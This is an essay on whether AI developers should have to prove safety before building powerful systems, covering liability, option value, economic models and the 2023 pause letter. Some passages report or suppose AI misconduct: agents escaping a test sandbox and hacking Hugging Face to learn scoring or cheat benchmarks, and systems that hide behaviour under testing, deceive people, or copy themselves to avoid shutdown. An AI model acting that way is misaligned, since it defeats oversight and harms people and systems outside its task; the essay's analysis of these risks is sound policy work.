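The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, thinks the burden of proof belongs instead on the people who warn of extinction. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He asks them, "What is the testable hypothesis?", what would falsify it, and how anyone would recognise that they were entering a danger zone. He complains that their usual answer is "You can't prove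 it won't happen!"

Andreessen has a lot of money at stake in AI. TIME reported that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. He argues that people paid to worry about AI have a motive to exaggerate, and the same suspicion applies to an investor who says there is nothing to worry about. But he also writes that pointing to motives isn't enough and that the arguments deserve an answer.

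His objection has some force. If no test result could count against a fear, no developer could meet the burden of proof, and the requirement would amount to a ban. But his own claim that AI will stay under human control has the same weakness. It is also a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, and he offers no test for it. His question about the danger zone is fair, and risk thresholds are an attempt to answer it.

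A later essay, *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, makes the point more carefully. It criticises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The essay calls for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems, because predictions about only the final system can't be checked in time to be useful. It agrees that demanding direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable.

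Thierer was writing about new technology in general when he argued in May 2022, before ChatGPT, that governments should treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty". He thinks critics should have to prove that a product is risky, not just imagine that it might do harm, and that their analysis should also count the costs of regulation. His main reason is that people discover most flaws by using things. He argues that requiring proof in advance stops this learning and also misses the harms that nobody thought of. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who must be sure of the outcome before they act will never act.

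Thierer, however, makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he puts autonomous weapons in this category. Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes a similar exception. Druzin and colleagues point out that when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can assign it a probability, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety and asks for less evidence that the harm is likely.

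Both exceptions narrow the disagreement a good deal. Thierer and the letter's supporters could agree that a film recommendation system should be unrestricted until someone shows that it does harm, and that some technologies are too dangerous for trial and error. They disagree about whether the next frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, belongs with film recommendations or with weapons. Neither side can settle this by appealing to a default rule about who must prove what, because the right default depends on which group the model belongs to.

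### Paying afterwards instead

Thierer generally prefers remedies after the event, such as lawsuits and product recalls, to restrictions beforehand. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has worked out how this could apply to AI. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take some well-established precaution. If a company runs all the standard tests and a criminal still uses its model for an enormous scam, the company probably owes nothing.

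Weil would hold AI companies strictly liable, as the law does people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. The companies would pay for harm their models cause even if they had been careful. Each company would decide for itself whether to release a model, since it knows the most about its own product, and would not have to convince a regulator of anything first.

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that kills a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages. Weil's solution is to make companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The court would award ordinary damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that a system that deceives people might have caused.

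Whether this is enough depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in any one case, and society values a life at $10 million. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the company can expect to pay up to $10 trillion per catastrophe, which covers a million deaths. If there are only 10, it can expect to pay up to $100 billion, which covers 10,000 deaths. Weil accepts that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need FDA-style approval after all.

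Liability also leaves much of the problem of proof for a court to solve. The victim still has to show that the AI system caused the injury, which the secrecy of the laboratories makes harder. The court then has to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, using the same shaky probabilities that make risk thresholds difficult to apply. Still, liability gives companies a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. It also works well alongside a requirement for proof, and Bengio and colleagues want both.

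### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, at least for strict rules.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence. They argue that the available research is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are difficult to measure, and the AI industry pays for much of the work. They also compare the demand for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three quotations with the identifying words removed and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes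 from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a letter that members of Congress wrote in 2024 about a California AI bill.

The similarity between the quotations can't show that the danger from AI is real, because someone resisting a false alarm would also ask for more evidence, in much the same words. But the similarity is a good reason to check who is asking for evidence and what they already know.

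Casper and colleagues found that five of the article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it didn't disclose. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Bommasani's group has since listed company ties for several of its members.

The more useful part of the reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process rules limit how they go about it, as a required nutrition label does. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of information can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce that information. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the United States had fully adopted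 one of them, a government institute for AI.

Put this way, the two sides are fairly close. By the summer of 2025, Bommasani's group was also urging governments to generate evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

This dispute supports the letter's standard less than its supporters might hope. The standard is a highly substantive rule, since it bars anyone from building a powerful system without well-justified confidence that its risks are manageable. Casper and colleagues defend registration and reporting requirements even when risks are uncertain, but they allow that uncertainty can count against a substantive rule, though not necessarily decisively. Someone who accepts their argument could require all developers to document their systems' risks and still let them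 build those systems.

### What would prove the danger?

If the people who warn about AI did have to prove their case, they probably could not do so in time. During the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, speaking for small islands threatened by rising seas, said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Conclusive proof that an AI system can end civilisation would likewise come too late to help the people who had asked for it.

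For other dangers, courts have accepted credible evidence short of proof as grounds for precaution. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2011 that states must take precautions when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". World trade judges have allowed governments to rely in good faith on a minority view among scientists if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". Druzin and colleagues cite both rulings.

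Applied to AI, this would require critics to first give a plausible account of how a certain kind of system could do grave harm, with some evidence that the steps in that account can happen. The burden of proof would then pass to the developer. This answers much of Andreessen's complaint, because a vague fear would not be enough to stop anyone. It also fits the request in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* for predictions about systems that exist today.

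Critics got some evidence of this kind in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had supposedly isolated them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The incident counts against the view that software does only what its owners want, since nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. The agents didn't need to be alive or to hate anyone to do this; they were pursuing a goal that came out of the test itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted something like it, but so would many people with far milder views, who think that AI systems are buggy and that companies are careless with them. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of agents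 temporarily, but it provides little evidence about whether they could lose control permanently, since people found out and were able to investigate.

The July break-in seems to have changed some minds. When the letter came out in 2023, nobody who ran OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed it. In September 2026, all three companies and Elon Musk's SpaceX endorsed a potential pause. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) links this change to "a series of troubling hacking incidents" and to striking new abilities in the models, so the break-in was probably only part of the reason. Years of published probability estimates had not led the companies to endorse a pause.

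David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, has repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as an attempt by the leading companies to capture their regulators. He and the investor Bill Gurley have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by those companies could preserve their lead. They see a warning from an AI company as weak evidence of danger, because the company might gain if people believe it.

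### Who is the letter's "we"?

The letter's standard allows powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its risks will be manageable. The institute didn't say who "we" are, but it did say that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects that the plan amounts to letting the industry regulate itself and that every part of it would benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public.

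Amodei had compared his evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's main objection is that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Without that requirement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and predicts that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

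Reading the letter's "we" as outside experts is a problem because the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have mostly worked with the companies that make them, and that will be hard to change quickly. Olson reports that many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders who worry about extinction. Rival companies consider METR's ties to Anthropic disqualifying.

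Olson describes distrust among investors, officials and competitors, and doesn't measure public opinion. People who share this distrust also disagree about what the government should do. Both Karpf and Sacks distrust the companies, but Karpf wants the government to regulate them harder, while Sacks wants it to ignore their requests for regulation.

Unlike companies or experts, a government can demand documents, punish lies and stop a release. In a democracy, voters can also remove it, which is presumably why the institute complained that the technology leaders were "unelected". But a government may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, or may not want the job. It may also have its own reasons to approve a dangerous system, since AI has become one of the few reliable sources of economic growth.

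Most members of the public can't evaluate a safety case, and nobody expects them to. But how much risk to accept, and in return for what, is a political question rather than a technical one, as the European Commission recognised in 2000. The people who would bear the risk have the strongest claim to answer it.

The most workable reading of "we" therefore divides the job among several groups, roughly as Bengio and colleagues propose. The public, through its elected government, would decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers would supply the evidence, experts without a stake in the result would test it, and a regulator would make the decision. This division also fits the letter's calls for regulators, auditors and liability.

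The letter doesn't address the risk to people whom a national regulator doesn't represent. A regulator in Washington answers to American voters, but if people lost control of a powerful AI system, the harm would extend beyond the United States. A farmer in Kenya would bear the risk without any say in the decision. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to cooperate against such threats, but no international body has the power to examine a frontier model and refuse permission to build it.

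## Why irreversible harm is said to justify waiting

The lack of an international body that can refuse permission to build powerful AI would matter less if governments could correct mistakes afterwards. People have managed most new technologies that way. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in mid-air, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue in the cabin, and manufacturers built stronger planes.

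Many supporters of the letter's standard think that developers might not get a second attempt at powerful AI. Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifice. If the first serious mistake does harm of this kind, trial and error fails, because the trial that reveals the mistake also causes the harm. OpenAI's 2023 plan to learn from releasing steadily stronger systems would then work only until one release went badly wrong. On this argument, developers should wait to build powerful AI until they have evidence of its safety.

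The argument assumes that the harm would be irreversible and that waiting would produce useful evidence. Economists studying wilderness and pollution showed in the 1970s why the argument needs both assumptions.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution treated uncertain effects as if they were certain. Suppose a government can dam a canyon now or in ten years, and doesn't know how much people will come to value the canyon. If it waits, it can decide whether to build the dam once it knows more about the canyon's value. If it builds now, it may learn the same facts in ten years, but too late to act on them. It can therefore be right to postpone a dam even if its expected benefits are greater than its expected costs.

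The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea in the same year. Economists use the term quasi-option value, or just option value, for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD explains that this gain arises only where people face uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI system would bring society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 5% chance it is dangerous. If the system is safe, waiting a year before building it would reduce the benefit by 10, because the benefit would arrive later.

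| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, and any danger comes to light | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |
| Build now, if the harm is reversible at a loss of 20 | 100 | −20 | 94 |

Building now is worth 45, so a developer who had to decide today should build. Waiting a year is worth almost twice as much if it reveals the danger, because the developer can then cancel the project. If the year reveals nothing, the developer has lost only time.

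Most waiting would reveal some dangers and miss others. If it reveals a share r of the dangerous cases and never gives a false alarm, it is worth

35.5 + 50r

This is more than 45 when r is above 19%. But if a year's delay means a loss of 50 instead of 10, waiting is worth only −2.5 + 50r, and is worthwhile only if it reveals more than 95% of the dangerous cases.

If people can reverse the harm at a loss of 20, building now is worth 94. That is more than waiting a year is worth, even if the wait would reveal everything, because building now and correcting any mistake loses less than the delay. So waiting is justified only if the harm is hard to reverse and people learn something in the meantime.

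Even when the argument works, it may support less than the letter's standard requires. By this arithmetic, a developer who waits a year, catches a fifth of the dangerous cases and then builds has chosen sensibly, but a 4% chance of danger remains, and few people would call that well-justified confidence. This gap closes as the possible loss grows. With a possible loss of 100,000, building after a year's wait makes sense only if the remaining chance of danger is below about 0.09%, which would require the wait to reveal over 98% of dangerous cases.

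The example also assumes that a developer who waits can still build later. Opponents of a pause worry that it might never end. Germany shut its seven oldest nuclear reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, for what was meant to be three months. None reopened, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the worry that a pause on AI would become permanent baffling. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. Grace compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you can never get warm again. Germany's experience with nuclear power fits this fairly well, since other countries went on building reactors and Germans could still change their minds. A pause that bound every country would be harder to escape, but also much harder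 to set up.

### Rules for when nobody knows the odds

The worked example relied on a 5% chance of danger. Expert estimates for AI range from negligible to more likely than not, so several writers have looked for a rule that depends less on the probability.

Sunstein, who rejects the broad precautionary principle, defends two narrow ones in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). For irreversible harm, he thinks society should be willing to pay extra to keep its options open, for the reasons Arrow, Fisher and Henry gave. For catastrophic harm, he wants regulators to take the worst outcomes seriously even when unlikely, and sometimes to add a margin of safety beyond what the average outcome would justify.

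The main difficulty, which Sunstein recognises, is that caution can cause irreversible losses too. A power company that scraps a coal plant can't get its money back. Delaying AI may cause worse losses, because people could die before a cure is found. Dario Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

This doesn't defeat the argument, because the calculation can include losses from delay, as it did with the 10 in the example. But calling a harm irreversible can't settle a dispute by itself. The two sides have to compare the size and likelihood of the permanent losses. Extinction differs from other permanent losses because nobody would be left to correct any other mistake.

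The philosopher Stephen Gardiner goes further in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defending a limited use of maximin, the rule that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst result of building is −1,000 and the worst result of never building is 0, so maximin rules out building. It would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which is why few people accept it as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed it would turn down a wonderful job in another city because the plane there might crash.

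Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet conditions he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must include outcomes they could not accept. He also requires the threat to be realistic.

AI plausibly meets most of these conditions, but it does not clearly meet the one that people care little about the gains they give up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and nobody who believes that can care little about the gains. A short wait satisfies the condition better than a permanent ban does, since it gives up a few years of benefits instead of all of them. Sunstein also objects that the advice is close to trivial where people do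 care little about the gains, since they should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so.

Maximin also supports waiting only if waiting avoids the worst outcome, and it may not. If the United States paused and China built the same dangerous system, the worst outcome of pausing would also be extinction. Maximin would then not favor either choice. The argument is much better suited to a pause that every major country observes.

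Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, and four co-authors base *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money can't keep playing to win it back, and taking the same small chance of ruin again and again makes ruin almost certain in the end. They reserve the principle for harm that can spread through a whole system. They applied it to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power, because they expected nuclear accidents at that scale to stay local.

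Ruin becomes nearly certain only if the risk from each new model does not fall fast enough. Suppose the first AI model in a series carries a 1% risk of extinction, and developers halve the risk with each new model. The total risk then stays below 2%, no matter how many models they build. Taleb's argument is therefore strongest against developers whose safety methods aren't improving faster than their models.

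Treating ruin as infinitely bad also fails to guide a choice when every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose building an AI system carries a 1% risk of extinction, while not building it leaves a 0.1% risk of extinction from a pandemic that the system could have stopped. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so neither looks better. To choose between them, people have to compare the probabilities, which requires the evidence that the argument was meant to do without.

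### What economic models of AI recommend

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the canyon would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built the dam. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for how much future hikers will value a canyon, but not for how a dam will affect the fish downstream, which may only become clear once the dam is built. Economists who have modelled AI reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about whether learning is independent in this sense.

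In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu, who signed the pause letter, and Lensman ask whether slowing a promising technology ever makes economic sense. They assume that society learns by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back.

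Leaving aside how the technologies improve over time, a sector should switch when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. In an invented example, the yearly gain is 10, the loss is 4,000, μ and λ are each 10%, and η is one half. The expected loss is 20 a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. If ten years pass without a disaster, μ falls to about 4% and the expected loss to about 8, which is less than the gain, so the sector should switch.

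In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt it first, and adoption typically speeds up later, once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

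The model's most surprising result is that when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. One reason is that, in the model, damage from misuse grows in proportion to the technology's capability. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it.

This supports a somewhat different kind of caution from the letter's. In the model, it is best to use a technology in some sectors while a disaster is still possible. The technology also keeps improving while nobody uses it, so a sector that waits ten years gets a much better product. A pause in development would stop that improvement, so society would lose more than it does from the delay in the model. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions should be interpreted with caution.

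The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because regulators can discover harms and react to them sooner. The case is even stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the real world.

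These are mostly harms that a society could survive and correct. The economists disagree about whether even these can be reversed, since Acemoglu and Lensman use education as their example of something irreversible. They suggest that once schools depend on chatbots, it may be impossible to go back even if students learn less. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so trying the technology early is not an acceptable way to learn about that risk.

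A small trial can sometimes let developers learn by doing without the full danger. Suppose that in the earlier example waiting teaches nothing, but a pilot a tenth of the size would reveal any danger while doing a tenth of the damage. The pilot would delay the full system, with the same loss of 10. It would then be worth 80.5, far more than building at full size. But if the pilot could do the whole 1,000 of damage, for instance by escaping from its makers, it would be worth only 35.5, no better than waiting and learning nothing. Much of the disagreement between the letter's supporters and OpenAI in 2023 was about whether anyone could contain such a trial.

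Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that can't be scaled back. The firm may know more than the regulator about the danger, and it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. A firm with private reasons for caution can go slower than the limit.

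Of the rules that offer this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a company might ignore a stricter rule if it expected the government to give in. The cap can be zero for a while, so a pause is one possible speed limit. But the letter's standard sets in advance the condition for proceeding, whereas a speed limit may allow some scaling up in order to learn.

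None of these three models deals specifically with extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model in 2023 in which AI speeds up economic growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether people in his model should use AI depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much they can benefit from extra consumption.

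The risk of extinction people should accept depends heavily on whether well-being has a ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that life today is worth 6 units of well-being and AI would make everyone a thousand times richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, it would reach about 12.9, and people should accept AI even with a 50% chance of extinction. If well-being can never exceed 7, they should refuse any risk above about 14%. Someone who is already comfortable has more to lose from death than to gain from more wealth. Better medicine is a stronger reason to take the risk, because a longer life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer.

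### Would a pause in 2023 have taught anyone anything?

Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. His question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (how far they pursue what people want) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

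In the worked example, this is the claim that r was too low in 2023 and is high enough now. Amodei could add that researchers without stronger models to test their ideas on might have spent the pause refining theories that later proved wrong.

The letter proposed using the six months to develop shared safety protocols and set up new regulators. This plan was an answer to his question, and none of it required a more capable model than GPT-4. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, too, waiting can be valuable for a reason besides learning, because it gives people time to pass laws and develop safeguards. Inspectors who started work in 2023 would have had three years of practice by the time the models became dangerous.

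The comparison with bacteria also seems overstated. Why Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users was already a perfectly good research question.

Amodei fairly replies that governments could build institutions without stopping AI training. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 while training continued. A pause therefore helps only if institutions would otherwise fall behind AI development.

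Whether they did fall behind depends partly on the ability to stop. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three things that safe development depends on: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge its risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back when safety requires it. (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Amodei's objection mainly concerns the first two. Even if a pause in 2023 had taught researchers little about alignment, it might have shown whether laboratories and governments could agree to stop and check on each other. Nobody tried, so laboratories and governments have to find that out now, when progress is faster and more money is at stake.

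Amodei is probably right that researchers could learn more about alignment from a six-month pause today than they could have in 2023. His remark is much less convincing as an argument against using the time to prepare. It also suggests that researchers will often learn less by waiting before a system exists than by studying it once it does. This is a difficulty for the letter's standard, which applies before anyone builds the system.

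Dario Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to allow time for one.

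Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, using the analogy of driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In the analogy, Amodei suggests slowing to about 50 km/h, while Häggström advises stopping the car.

The comparison to driving in fog near a cliff shows why slowing down isn't enough when the edge is invisible and the fall is fatal. But the driver still has to get somewhere, so it matters whether the fog will lift or someone can find the edge. To make AI's risks easier to see, Lifland proposes years of safety research and a treaty. If neither would do that, the pause would have to be permanent, and the case for it could no longer rest on option value, the benefit of keeping the choice to build AI later.

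### Can anyone undo the harm?

Some AI mistakes are easy to correct. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in an afternoon. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, thousands of people may have copies that the company can't switch off. Switching a model off also can't reverse harm already done, such as deaths in a pandemic that a criminal used the model to start.

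*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that society will be able to correct most of AI's mistakes. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people had to reorganise their work around them. They expect hospitals or power companies to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. Flaws would show up while still small, and operators could manage them with familiar methods such as audits and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, so it can absorb harm and recover, than impose drastic restrictions out of fear of superintelligence.

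If they are right, AI belongs in the last row of the table, where building now is worth 94.

People who fear loss of control doubt that an AI system's flaws would show up in time. A system that could detect that it was being tested could behave well in unimportant jobs and differently once it had power, and it might copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. The EU's AI Act requires a way to deactivate some systems safely, but Druzin and colleagues consider it debatable how well such measures would work in practice.

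Critics of the 2023 letter point to what has happened since. In June, the Internet Governance Project (2026) observed that AI had spread and improved for three years "yet humans are still around", and that unemployment was only 4.3%. This is some evidence against predictions of disaster by then, but only weak evidence against other predictions. In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman, with the numbers used earlier, three years without disaster lower its probability only from 10% to 7.6%. They lower it even less if the danger comes only from systems much stronger than those of 2023, because both sides would then have expected no disaster in those years. Amodei's point about bacteria also applies to reassuring evidence.

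The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was more informative because it involved agents that could act on their own. Each side can find support in it. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and people learned from it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Amodei describes the agents as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

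That forecast is a personal judgement, and even if it came true, the damage might not be irreversible. A few of the worst hurricanes have together cost as much, and the countries they hit rebuilt. For people to lose control permanently, the agents would also have to survive every attempt to remove them. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful, but July's attack isn't enough to tell how far.

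The view of AI as a normal technology is harder to defend in the case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei says that this began to drive progress around the summer of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow depends on hospitals and schools being cautious, but an AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training. Fewer outsiders would see the model's flaws, and there might be less time between a small mistake and a large one.

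The AI researcher David Krueger told Fortune (2026) that it would be "insane" to let AI improve itself and to give up the controls completely unless it was clearly aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that people can choose not to hand over the controls. But people who do hand them over may be unable to take them back, so the case for demanding evidence first is far stronger for that step than for releasing another chatbot that its makers can withdraw.

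## Whether any developer could meet the standard

Requiring evidence that the risks of powerful AI are manageable before anyone builds it makes sense only if someone could eventually supply that evidence. Scott Aaronson raised this difficulty within days of the 2023 letter. He was spending a year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, and had not signed. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories four questions. One was whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press. Another was when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, "or at least that the risks of pausing exceeded the risks of scaling", and why the precautionary principle would not apply forever.

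Aaronson's test allows a pause to end either because people learn that AI is safe or because they decide that waiting has become more dangerous than resuming. The letter's standard allows only the first reason. If a pandemic broke out during a pause and only a stronger model could stop it, someone using Aaronson's test might resume development at once. Under the letter's standard, they would still need confidence that the model's risks were manageable.

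Aaronson gave one answer on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI scaling shut down entirely. On that view, scaling is safe only when people understand AI systems so deeply that they can "mathematically explain why they won't do anything bad". Aaronson didn't share the view but thought it consistent. He was more puzzled by signatories who had ridiculed GPT models' abilities until about a week earlier.

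Aaronson's view of the danger has since changed a great deal, as the posts in his *Archive for the 'The Fate of Humanity' Category* show. On 7 August 2026 he noted that AI systems were breaking out of test environments and hacking into servers, which people had once been ridiculed for predicting. He took some comfort that they were doing it to cheat on benchmarks and that nobody had died. In 2023 he had said that one major human tragedy caused by generative AI might be enough to make him support a pause. By 15 September 2026 he had concluded that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation, and that he himself had been wrong.

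In October, Aaronson urged mathematicians and computer scientists to hold AI companies to account for "pacing AI progress" (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Pacing is a weaker demand than pausing. Daniel Eth, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. On 25 November, after a week of striking AI results in mathematics, Aaronson compared events to the beginning of a singularity, but again did not call for a pause (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). He has changed his mind about how dangerous AI is, but his earlier question still needs an answer.

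There are at least four objections to the letter's standard. Nobody can prove that a system will never do harm, and tests can't rule out very rare failures. A system also has to exist before anyone can study it. Finally, there is no agreed test for whether someone is "confident" that a system's risks are manageable.

### Proving that something won't happen

People prove negatives fairly often. Euclid proved there is no largest prime number, and Bethe was sure a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere because the physics ruled it out.

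Rice's theorem, a computer science result published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, seems to support the objection, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular program. It shows that no single procedure can examine every possible computer program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never helping anyone build a weapon. A developer has to judge only one program and can choose to build one that is easy to check, much as a building inspector can approve a house made of standard beams without being able to assess every structure anyone might imagine.

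The standard is difficult to meet because nobody designed today's AI models to be easy to check. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that an inspector could review.

The Future of Life Institute asked for "well justified" confidence, which is less than proof. If a regulator required literal proof, no frontier model could pass, and the rule would amount to a ban. The regulator might instead lose patience and accept a substitute, such as a file of several thousand pages or a proof of something narrow and irrelevant, like a guarantee that the model never swears. Either substitute would be worse than an honest estimate of the remaining risk.

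### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model fails less than once in a million uses. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a model's failure rate is one in a million, it has about a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. So if the model does get through them, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because showing that a failure rate is below p at that confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 4.6 million. If one trial fails, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

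An AI developer may be able to afford three million trials. At ten cents each, they would cost $300,000, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. But an aircraft maker would have to fly a plane for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to show in the same way that it meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

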